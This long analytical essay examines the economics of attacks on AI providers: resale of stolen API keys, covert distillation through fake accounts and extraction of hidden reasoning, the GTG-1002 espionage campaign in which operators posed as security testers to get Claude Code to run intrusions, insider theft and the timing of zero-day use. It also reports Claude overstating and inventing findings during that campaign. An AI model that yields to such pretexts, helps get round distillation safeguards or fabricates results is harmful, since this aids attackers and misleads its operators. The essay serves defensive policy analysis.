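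Many of these measures protect one victim at the expense of another. If one Azure customer in ten caps its keys, the reseller has to discard about two extra keys a month, which costs it roughly $55, and the other nine customers pay for the computing. A cap is still worthwhile for the customers who set one, but it hardly changes the total amount of crime. Microsoft predicted that Storm-2139 would probably resume its attacks once it had new keys.

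If Microsoft capped every key by default, the group could turn to other providers. One defendant had already built a version of the proxy for Google's cloud, and teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* reports evidence that the group had also targeted OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. Measures against the reseller's website, payment accounts or reputation would still affect it after it switched providers, because it needs these whichever company's keys it steals. But its subscribers could move to a rival reseller, so seizing one reseller's website achieves less when several others are operating.

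If a defence made all reselling unprofitable, the invented group would go back to its next-best fraud, which earns $40 an hour, and its monthly income would fall from $9,000 to $6,000. Whether the public would be better off depends on the fraud. Mining cryptocurrency on a company's computers mostly adds to a bill the company can afford, but emptying pensioners' bank accounts could do far more harm than stealing $30,000 worth of computing from large firms.

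## Commercial rivals: copying a model through its own interface

Some of the resellers who trade in stolen access also serve AI companies. A developer can send a rival's model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. The new model picks up some of the rival model's skills, but not a copy of its weights.

A company that does this fits none of the four types of attacker. It has a large lawful budget, skilled engineers and a product to release, and it doesn't need to break in, because its rival already sells answers to the public. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a Chinese competitor has to hide who is asking.

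### Who is accused, and of what

The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from the same month, covers seven companies. It leaves out StepFun and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed a combined 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

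According to the advisory, the companies use the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and services that pass requests on to many models. They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of programmers. To get around the ban on China, they go through resellers known as transfer stations, which open accounts with false identities and often pay with stolen cards. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

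Rivals have also allegedly collected other people's exchanges with a model instead of asking it questions in bulk themselves. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved exchanges for training. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors. MiniMax allegedly set up a shell company that resells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to record what its users ask and receive.

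The campaigns differed greatly in how heavily they used each account. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* gives figures from a letter that Anthropic sent to two US senators in June. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes an attempt in July to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The last column shows exchanges per account per day.

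| Campaign | Exchanges | Days | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | 1 | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Z.AI, one pipeline in June | 770,609 | 10 | 273 | about 280 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 45 | almost 25,000 | 26 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | over 400,000 | 20 | over 1,500 | 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | almost 300,000 | 10 | 5,380 | 6 |
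| Against OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 2 | over 4,000 | 2 |

An account that makes 860 exchanges a day sends a request every 100 seconds around the clock. That is heavy use, but a programmer with a coding agent could send several hundred requests in a working day. The accounts in the bottom two rows would look like light users' accounts.

All of these attributions come from the targeted companies or the US government. Anthropic based its February attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. Some metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These details are specific, but outsiders can't check them. OpenAI linked the core of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot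 but offered no hard evidence, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026).

The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025, months before GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The replies and the case that distillation is ordinary

Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot denies that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credits changes to the architecture. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The expert quoted in that article, Tian Feng, called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He used to run a research institute at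 SenseTime, a company that Anthropic accused three months later. PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy dismissed an earlier White House memo on distillation as "pure slander".

In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, the legal scholar Sokhansanj (2026) argues that distillation is common practice and that "theft" is the wrong word for it. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to each other. Copyright doesn't protect text that a model wrote without enough human authorship, and answers that anyone with an account can get are hardly trade secrets. AI developers have also built their models on other people's work. Anthropic is contesting music publishers' claims, one for more than $3 billion, that it trained Claude on song lyrics without a licence.

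This is a good defence of distillation in general, which Anthropic also calls legitimate. But Anthropic objects to covert campaigns that rely on fake accounts, and Sokhansanj agrees that companies most clearly break the law when they use unlawful means to get around access controls.

Part of his argument is now out of date. In July, he wrote that the trade-secret case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, and that there was no evidence of this. In September, Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had obtained it. Independent researchers had shown in early July that this was possible with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

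People still disagree about how much distillation contributes to Chinese models. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* quotes a US official who considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Sokhansanj pointed out that DeepSeek had one of China's best models but accounted for only 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's February figures. Anthropic has since attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July.

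### What 151 million answers cost

Anthropic lists Opus 4.6, one of the models Alibaba allegedly targeted, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The average length of the exchanges isn't public, so any estimate of the total cost has to assume one.

| Assumed exchange | Tokens in | Tokens out | Price each | 151 million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 500 | 500 | 1.5 cents | $2.3 million |
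| Worked solution | 2,000 | 2,000 | 6 cents | $9.1 million |
| One step in a long programming task | 20,000 | 2,000 | 15 cents | $22.7 million |

Even the highest of these is less than a third of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. But buying answers doesn't fully replace the cost of training, because the buyer still has to train a model on them.

A fairer comparison is with other ways of getting the same data. If an expert paid $40 an hour takes half an hour to write a worked solution, it costs $20. Having experts write one in a hundred of the exchanges would cost $30 million. The company could also have its own model write the answers. At RAND's figure of under half a cent per thousand tokens, each 4,000-token exchange would cost less than 2 cents, compared with 6 cents from Claude. A company that pays the higher price is paying for answers its own model can't produce.

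Copying a model may take far fewer than 151 million answers. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's models. Even at a dollar each, the answers would have cost about $5,000. A campaign of that size would be very hard to notice.

The company probably paid less than the list price. At 6 cents an exchange, an account with 860 exchanges a day uses about $1,550 of service a month. If a $200 subscription allowed that much, the company would pay about an eighth of the list price. This is why the advisory recommends comparing what each subscriber pays with how much they use. A company that forwards its customers' requests can also recover part of the cost from them. If a customer pays 2 cents for a request that costs 6 cents on Claude, the training example costs the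 company 4 cents.

The advisory calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data from distillation. At $25 per million tokens, ten billion tokens of answers would cost $250,000, less than 5% of DeepSeek's figure. The larger omission is what the American companies spent developing the models that generated the answers.

### How a cap turns into a price for identities

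A limit on each account doesn't stop a company that can open more of them. At 3 million exchanges a day, a cap of 100 would require 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500. The expense of the extra accounts depends on what a false identity costs and how long it lasts:

added cost per exchange = cost of an identity ÷ (exchanges per day × days until the ban)

The table applies this to all 151 million exchanges. The $10 identity is a phone number and a payment card, as in the earlier example for script users. The $100 identity must also pass a document check. These prices are invented.

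| Cost of an identity | Exchanges per day | Days until the ban | Accounts needed | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 860 | 30 | 5,900 | $59,000 |
| $10 | 100 | 30 | 50,000 | $500,000 |
| $10 | 100 | 3 | 503,000 | $5 million |
| $100 | 100 | 3 | 503,000 | $50 million |

Suppose the answers let the company release a product two months earlier, and each month is worth $20 million, for a total gain of $40 million. The company pays $9 million for the answers and another $1 million for 20 engineers who each spend 500 hours on the project at $100 an hour. Distillation is still profitable with the defences in the first three rows, and becomes unprofitable only with those in the last row.

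The effects of the three measures multiply, so each is weak alone. Without the cap, the $100 identities would add only about $6 million. The price of false identities might also rise if a buyer needed 503,000 of them, in which case the third row would cost more than $5 million.

### A firm as an attacker

Companies should fit the condition for attacking at least as well as criminals do. They have accountants, a product schedule and a fairly clear idea of what a better model is worth. Z.AI's alleged behaviour closely followed how hard extraction was. Anthropic says that Z.AI gave up on extracting cyber skills from Claude Fable because the safeguards were degrading the results, and that its staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and a model from another American company, expressly because they judged the safeguards weaker.

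Firms are also more patient than most criminals. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Another laboratory tested more than 12,000 techniques for extracting Claude's reasoning, one per request, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign. At 6 cents per request, the search would have cost about $720.

Firms can buy most of the infrastructure they need from resellers. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so resellers can spread the cost of their networks over several clients.

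Unlike a gang, a large company can lose its good name, shareholders and foreign customers. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* reports that Alibaba's shares fell 4.4% in Hong Kong after the June letter became public, while an index of technology companies fell 1.6%. For a company worth $200 billion, that 2.8-point difference would be $5.6 billion, hundreds of times the estimated bill for the answers. But Alibaba had also just sued over its place on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, and one analyst expected the distillation claims to do little damage to its reputation.

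The accusation doesn't seem to have changed Alibaba's behaviour. Anthropic's two sets of figures imply at least 122 million exchanges between 6 June and the end of July, or 2.2 million a day, compared with an average of 640,000 a day in the six weeks before. The increase could be smaller if Anthropic later found traffic from May that it had missed at first.

The Chinese government may tolerate the campaigns, but the evidence here doesn't show that it directs them. According to the advisory, they took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but its summary and the opening of its attribution section give no evidence for this. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times, found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper but doesn't tell companies to distil American models. The government has known of the allegations since at least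 July 2026, when US officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators. The regulators defended the technique and made no concrete commitments.

### Which defences pay

Identity checks raise the price of each account, but they mostly inconvenience honest customers, some of whom have good reasons not to send a company their passport. Suppose a provider has ten million accounts, 5,000 of them fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It flags 4,500 fraudulent accounts and about 10,000 honest ones. If each honest customer pays $20 a month, banning every flagged account would lose the provider about $200,000 a month from honest customers. If it asked for identification instead and 5% of the honest customers left, it would lose about 500 customers and $10,000 a month. Anthropic bans accounts when it is confident that they belong to a distillation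 campaign, and it can ask for identification when it sees only signs of possible abuse.

A low cap for everyone would be worse, because it would stop programmers partway through a working day. Providers could lift the cap for customers who verify their identity, though that would make verified accounts more valuable to resellers.

Detection across accounts is better suited to campaigns like Moonshot's, in which no single account looks unusual. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against them together. If this cut the life of an account from 30 days to three, it would increase what attackers spend on identities as much as a tenfold rise in price would, without affecting customers who are not under suspicion. Providers can also detect more by sharing information, because the same resellers serve several laboratories and buy from several providers. OpenAI,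 Anthropic and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts. Anthropic says antitrust rules make this harder and has asked Congress to help.

Detection works less well on transcripts that ordinary people produced. When a reseller records a programmer's real work and sells the transcripts, nothing about the requests looks like distillation, so the provider has to find the reseller or make the transcripts less useful.

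The most valuable thing to withhold is the model's reasoning, which can contain steps that the final answer leaves out. Claude now gives only a summary of it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning 54% of the time from GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra with newer safeguards. If each attempt costs 6 cents and succeeds independently, the average cost of recovering one piece of reasoning has risen from 11 cents to $30. OpenAI designed the test, and a patient rival may find an attack that the test left out.

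In the invented example, suppose withholding the reasoning cut the value of the answers from $40 million to $12 million. The $10 identities in the third row would then be enough to make distillation unprofitable, because the total cost is about $15 million. Withholding the reasoning also hurts honest customers, who can no longer read it in full to see where an answer went wrong.

The advisory also recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This is riskier for honest customers. In the example with ten million accounts, about 10,000 of them would get worse answers without knowing why. The advisory says the Chinese companies have systems for detecting such countermeasures. An ordinary customer probably has none, so the distiller may notice the altered answers first.

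Some evidence suggests that such defences work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. The claim comes from one anonymous source, and Z.AI did release another model, GLM-5.4, that month.

The law affects F, the expected penalty. Under the US computer fraud law, breaking a website's terms of service generally isn't enough for a case. Sokhansanj thinks returning under a false name after the provider has cut off access might be enough. A ban can therefore help a later lawsuit even if the rival opens a new account the same day.

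Sanctions could cost a large company much more than a lawsuit. If they would cost it $5 billion, a 1% risk of sanctions is an expected loss of $50 million, more than the $30 million profit in the example. A start-up with few foreign customers has less to lose. In July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and trade restrictions over covert distillation. By mid-October, the government had not put any company on its trade blacklist for covert distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

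The US has since restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. The rule applies whether or not a company distils, so it gives companies no reason to stop distilling. It could make distillation more attractive, because a company with fewer chips has more to gain from answers computed on someone else's.

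## State groups: espionage campaigns and the threat to model weights

Distillation gives a rival some of a model's skills. An intelligence service may want the weights, or the knowledge of how to build the next model. It can also use AI to spy on other targets. No public account of the campaigns below mentions stolen weights, but the campaigns show what state groups will spend on an operation and what they keep in reserve.

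### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

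The operators chose the targets and built a framework that divided each break-in into small tasks for copies of Claude. They told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing an attack, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

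If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because the operators had to check Claude's output, which often overstated findings and sometimes made them up. Some of the passwords it reported didn't work, for instance. Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks* reports that as many as four break-ins succeeded, or about 13% of the targets, and that the US government was not among the victims.

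Apart from the framework, the group built little of its own and relied mostly on free tools that security testers use. Anthropic saw little advanced exploit development. The group also seems to have passed its access to other teams once it had collected what it wanted. A state can therefore run a cheap operation with ordinary tools and save its best exploits for another target.

Outsiders have had little evidence to examine. Anthropic's account contains no IP addresses, domain names or file fingerprints that other companies could use to look for the same intruders. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025) notes that the company didn't reveal how it detected the operation or why it blamed China. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute raised the same questions in Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global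 organizations* (2025), and the Chinese embassy called the attribution "unfounded speculation". Anthropic told Mint that it relied on the hackers' digital infrastructure and other clues. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks, says only that the group has a "likely China nexus".

These objections concern who was behind the campaign more than what happened. Anthropic could see the requests on its own servers, so it was well placed to judge how much work Claude did. But it recommends Claude for cyber defence in the same document, which gives it a commercial reason to emphasise the danger.

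### Later campaigns against Ukraine, Taiwan and the United States

In September 2026, Anthropic described a campaign against Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic targets that used methods consistent with those of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group based in Russia. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the attackers sent deceptive messages, hijacked hotel Wi-Fi and took over WhatsApp accounts, using AI at nearly every stage. They also allegedly used AI to build a system that rewrote their malware whenever security software detected it. Such a system makes detection much less of a setback for the attacker, but it can't restore a software flaw that the maker has fixed.

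CyberScoop quotes Anthropic's conclusion that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". An activist using stolen keys, scattered criminals and the suspected Russian operator had each run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Companies can no longer assume that an elaborate attack comes from a government or a crude one from an amateur.

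Anthropic can observe only the attackers who use Claude. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) cites the Taiwanese security company TeamT5, which reports that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models. It also describes an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026, in which up to eight AI agents worked for four days, compromised at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The company that analysed the attack couldn't tell which model the attackers had used, and Taiwan's digital ministry didn't name a culprit.

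On 4 December 2026, the New York Times reported that US officials suspected hackers linked to China of using an AI tool called Artex to break into several US agencies. The claim is unconfirmed. The FBI declined to comment and the Chinese embassy denied it, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* says that the New York Times linked Artex to suspected intrusions at the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Department of Agriculture. The suspected breaches also included an unclassified CIA system for analysing public information. An FBI alert about Artex on 13 November did not mention these breaches or China.

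Anyone can download Artex, so its use is weak evidence of who the attackers were. Researchers had found more than 1,600 exposed Artex control panels by early November. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* reports that a Chinese engineer released it to help organisations defend themselves, and that such tools launch large numbers of attacks on known but unpatched flaws. If the officials are right, some of the intrusions may have succeeded because an agency hadn't taken the SL1 measure of installing updates.

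### The Linwei Ding case

An employee can take secrets without an exploit. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had access to confidential information about the computers that train its models. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he copied files to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. Prosecutors at first counted more than 500 files, and later more than 1,000. The files covered Google's AI chips, a network card and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Ding therefore took knowledge of how to build AI systems, but not model weights.

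Even the higher count averages only about three files a day, so a hardware limit designed to slow the theft of terabytes would not have hindered him.

While still at Google, Ding became involved with one Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and founded another, Zhisuan, which proposed to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* says that when he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his ID card to make it look like he was at the office.

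The courts have not established that Ding was working for a state. In January 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) quotes an FBI official who called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a judge threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August because there was too little evidence that, while copying the files, Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme only in late 2023, after he had copied the files.

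On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison for the remaining seven counts. He must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding was appealing in October, when the State Department sanctioned his business network. The sanctions cover five entities, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

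Suppose an engineer in a similar position earns $300,000 a year. A year in prison and $214,000 in payments would cost the engineer about $514,000, including lost salary but not legal fees or damage to their career. If the engineer thinks there is an even chance of conviction, the expected penalty is $257,000. Someone who hopes to found a company worth tens of millions might accept that. An agency that recruits such an employee faces even less risk, because it loses only a source if the employee goes to prison.

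### What intelligence agencies are short of

State operators usually attack assigned targets with tools their agency has already paid for. In August 2026, the US Justice Department seized web addresses belonging to QScan, which searched networks for weaknesses, and QTRouter, which hid where traffic came from. Lee says a Chinese contractor's clients for this work included the Ministry of State Security and the army, and that the group behind the tools operated from 2018 to 2026. After years of use, scanning one more network would have cost these clients very little.

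Such an agency is mainly short of exploits, hidden access to valuable networks, skilled staff and diplomatic tolerance. AI eases the staff shortage most directly, as GTG-1002 shows. It can also help the agency find exploits, but others using AI may find and fix the same flaws.

Ordinary espionage seems to do little diplomatic damage. When an interviewer asked Donald Trump about Chinese spying, he answered, "We spy on China, they spy on us," according to Gulf News. Stealing a leading model might provoke a stronger reaction. The United States sanctioned five entities over Ding's files even though his espionage conviction had already collapsed.

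### When to use a zero-day

An agency that uses a zero-day today may not have it tomorrow. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model the choice between using such a resource now and waiting for something more important. Each year, the agency sees what is currently at stake and uses the resource only if the stakes reach a threshold it has chosen. The value of the resource is:

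V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

Some of these letters meant something else in the condition for attacking. Here q is the chance that this year's stakes reach the threshold, and G is the average gain when they do. S, which Axelrod and Iliev call stealth, is the chance that the resource still works next year if the agency uses it now. P, or persistence, is that chance if the agency doesn't use it now. The discount factor w makes next year's gains worth less than this year's.

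The first part of the equation covers years in which the agency uses the resource. It gets G immediately and has a chance S of still owning something worth V next year. In the other years, it gets nothing now but has a better chance, P, of keeping the resource. Since V appears on both sides, it has to be solved for:

V = qG ÷ [1 − wP + qw(P − S)]

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, with w = 0.9 and P = 0.8. If S is 0.5 and the threshold is 2, the agency acts in five years out of six and gains 4 on average when it acts. The numerator is then 3.33 and the denominator is 0.505, so V is 6.60. The table gives V at each threshold, both for this target and for one whose better detection cuts S to 0.1.

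| Threshold | Chance of use each year (q) | Average gain (G) | Value if S = 0.5 | Value if S = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.5 | 6.36 | 3.85 |
| 2 | 83% | 4 | **6.60** | 4.14 |
| 3 | 67% | 4.5 | 6.52 | **4.29** |
| 4 | 50% | 5 | 6.02 | 4.20 |
| 5 | 33% | 5.5 | 4.95 | 3.74 |
| 6 | 17% | 6 | 3.08 | 2.60 |

Better detection raises the best threshold from 2 to 3, reduces the value of the resource by 35%, and lowers the agency's expected number of uses from 1.85 to 1. Most of the drop in uses occurs because the agency loses the resource sooner, not because it becomes more patient. Even if the agency kept the threshold at 2, it would expect only 1.06 uses.

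The model predicts how much detection hurts an agency better than it predicts when the agency will act. At S = 0.1, an agency that wrongly stayed at a threshold of 2 would lose less than 4% of the value, so even a careful agency has little reason to time its action exactly.

Finding and fixing flaws faster, by contrast, encourages attackers to use their exploits sooner. If P fell from 0.8 to 0.2 while S stayed at 0.1, the best threshold would drop from 3 to 1, because an unused exploit would be unlikely to last. For this reason, Axelrod and Iliev expected the growing market in zero-days to encourage earlier use. AI tools that find flaws should do the same, so defenders may see more attacks even as attackers' stockpiles lose value.

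International stakes are also less evenly spread than the rolls of a die, so Axelrod and Iliev suggest replacing the six values with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The best threshold is then 8 with S = 0.5 and 16 with S = 0.1, and the stakes reach 16 only one year in three. If an agency considers a leading model's weights to be such a rare, high-stakes target, it may be saving its best exploits for them, so a laboratory that has seen only crude attacks should not conclude that states have nothing better.

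Real values of S and P are hard to find. Axelrod and Iliev cite an average duration of 312 days for a zero-day attack, which would put S at about 0.3 if the yearly risk of discovery were constant. RAND's average lifetime of 6.9 years would put P at about 0.87. With those values and the even stakes, the best threshold is again 3, but both averages combine many different flaws and targets.

### Where agencies depart from the model

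In 2010, China abruptly stopped exporting rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics, while Japan was holding a Chinese trawler captain. Japan released him within three days. Axelrod and Iliev include this case, though it wasn't a cyberattack, because China controlled 97% of exports and could probably have kept that power in reserve for years. Once China used it, other countries invested in their own production. By the model's standards, the captain's release wasn't worth what China gave up.

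Stuxnet, the worm that disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, fits the predicted timing better. It relied on four zero-days, any of which might have been patched, and the attackers considered the stakes very high. But the code escaped and became public, which weakened the international norm against industrial sabotage and alerted others to the danger. Axelrod and Iliev doubt that the attackers gave those consequences enough weight in G.

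Chinese espionage in the early 2010s fits the model less well, because the hackers used tools that victims often detected, and used them when little was at stake. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that the hackers expected their tools to become obsolete soon, or expected careless targets not to notice. Both explanations are plausible, but the second also shows how easily someone can choose S and P afterwards to fit what happened.

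The model also assumes one owner, one target and stakes that don't depend on earlier events. A real zero-day may work against hundreds of targets at once, and an agency may use it early because it needs results before its next budget. Axelrod and Iliev leave out how two states respond to each other's attacks, although they recommend studying it. GTG-1002 mostly avoided the problem by using tools it didn't mind losing.

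### What the laboratories promise, and what they have

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its published plan for handling dangerous models. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that the 2026 version requires the company's security to cover insider threats. The policy recommends that the whole industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and it cites RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4). thezvi calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change it at any time and doesn't promise to meet the industry recommendations if others don't.

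In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic placed sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-days "out of scope" for its current safeguards, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The company added that no other leading developer could stop them either.

Google DeepMind's policy aims for a lower level of security, based on who might steal a model to make chemical or biological weapons. That argument doesn't cover a state that wants the model for espionage or its own AI industry.

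On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. SL3 is meant to stop large criminal groups and ordinary insiders, while SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop states. The Greek site newmoney's *Financial Times* notes that the rating is a judgement of how well the companies could resist theft and doesn't mean anyone has stolen a model.

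According to The Straits Times, Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems. Anthropic also said that it keeps some details of its security private so that attackers can't use them. According to Newsit, OpenAI told the Financial Times that model security is a main priority and that it has several layers of protection, some of which use AI.

An outside assessment could be too harsh if a company doesn't talk about its good defences, or too generous because outsiders can't see every mistake. This matters less for Anthropic, which concedes in its own risk report that it can't stop the most capable states. The evidence about OpenAI is thinner. It comes from the two anonymous sources and from Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies and says neither fully meets SL3.

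### Which defences pay against a state

A defence can protect a laboratory from a state without being unbeatable. A leading cyber power's OC4 operations have a hundred or more targets each year, and a laboratory at SL3 could be one of them. At SL4, the attacker would probably need one of its few OC5 operations, so it would have to choose the laboratory over targets such as foreign armies and nuclear programmes. An operation at the $1 billion ceiling with a 50% chance of success would make sense only if the weights were worth more than $2 billion to the state. Some may be worth that much, since Newsit puts investment in the strongest models in the billions.

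Isolation should protect unreleased models best. Researchers can keep their weights on machines with no outside connection, while a model that serves customers has to stay reachable. An unreleased model is also likely to be more valuable to a thief, because nobody can buy its answers yet.

Vetting has to continue after hiring. Ding started copying files about three years after he joined Google, so a background check when he was hired in 2019 would probably have found nothing. Regularly asking staff about outside business interests, or comparing badge records with login locations, might have raised suspicion earlier. If companies treated foreign-born staff as suspects, they would lose good researchers and miss any thief who didn't fit the stereotype.

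Compartmentalisation limits what one employee can take. If an agency must recruit someone in each of four compartments, and each recruit has a 50% chance of escaping notice, its chance of getting all the material it needs is about 6%. A thief may still profit from a single compartment. For example, a start-up could benefit from the designs for Google's network card alone.

Detection helps most before the attacker has finished copying the weights. If a hardware limit makes copying take 23 days, a security team that notices after five days has lost only about a fifth of the file, which is of little use to the attacker. If the team notices after the copy is complete, the attacker may lose its zero-day exploit, but that mainly protects the next target. A state that wants one particular model may willingly accept the loss.

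Companies can't do all of this themselves. Rosen wants the government to give them classified threat assessments and specialist help, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the laboratories should have to do much more. Only governments can seize an attacker's infrastructure through the courts or impose sanctions. But CISA, a US agency and an obvious source of help, has lost jobs and gone nearly two years without a Senate-confirmed leader, The Straits Times reports.

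### The cost to research speed

Rosen acknowledges that isolation, stricter control of suppliers and limits on staff access could slow model development. That is the best argument against these measures, because a company can lose its lead through slow development as well as through theft.

Suppose a laboratory is six months ahead of its foreign rivals, and each year there is a 20% chance that a state steals its weights and wipes out the lead. Strict security would cut the chance to 5% but slow research by 10%, or 1.2 months a year. It would save an average of 0.9 months of lead a year, less than the delay it causes, so the laboratory would be better off without it. The same security would be worthwhile if the lead were more than eight months.

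There are other reasons not to defend against OC5 operations. Stolen weights lose value as models become outdated, and a rival that can distil a model may gain less from stealing it. If the RAND experts who thought an OC5 operation unstoppable are right, a company might also accept all the delays that the defences cause and still lose its weights to a determined state.

But months of lead are a poor measure of the harm to everyone else, because some models may soon have abilities that nobody wants a hostile state to have. Daily Sabah reported that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency said unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although US officials said the risk was not immediate or widespread. If stolen weights gave a state the same discoveries, it could read some of the encrypted messages it had already collected.

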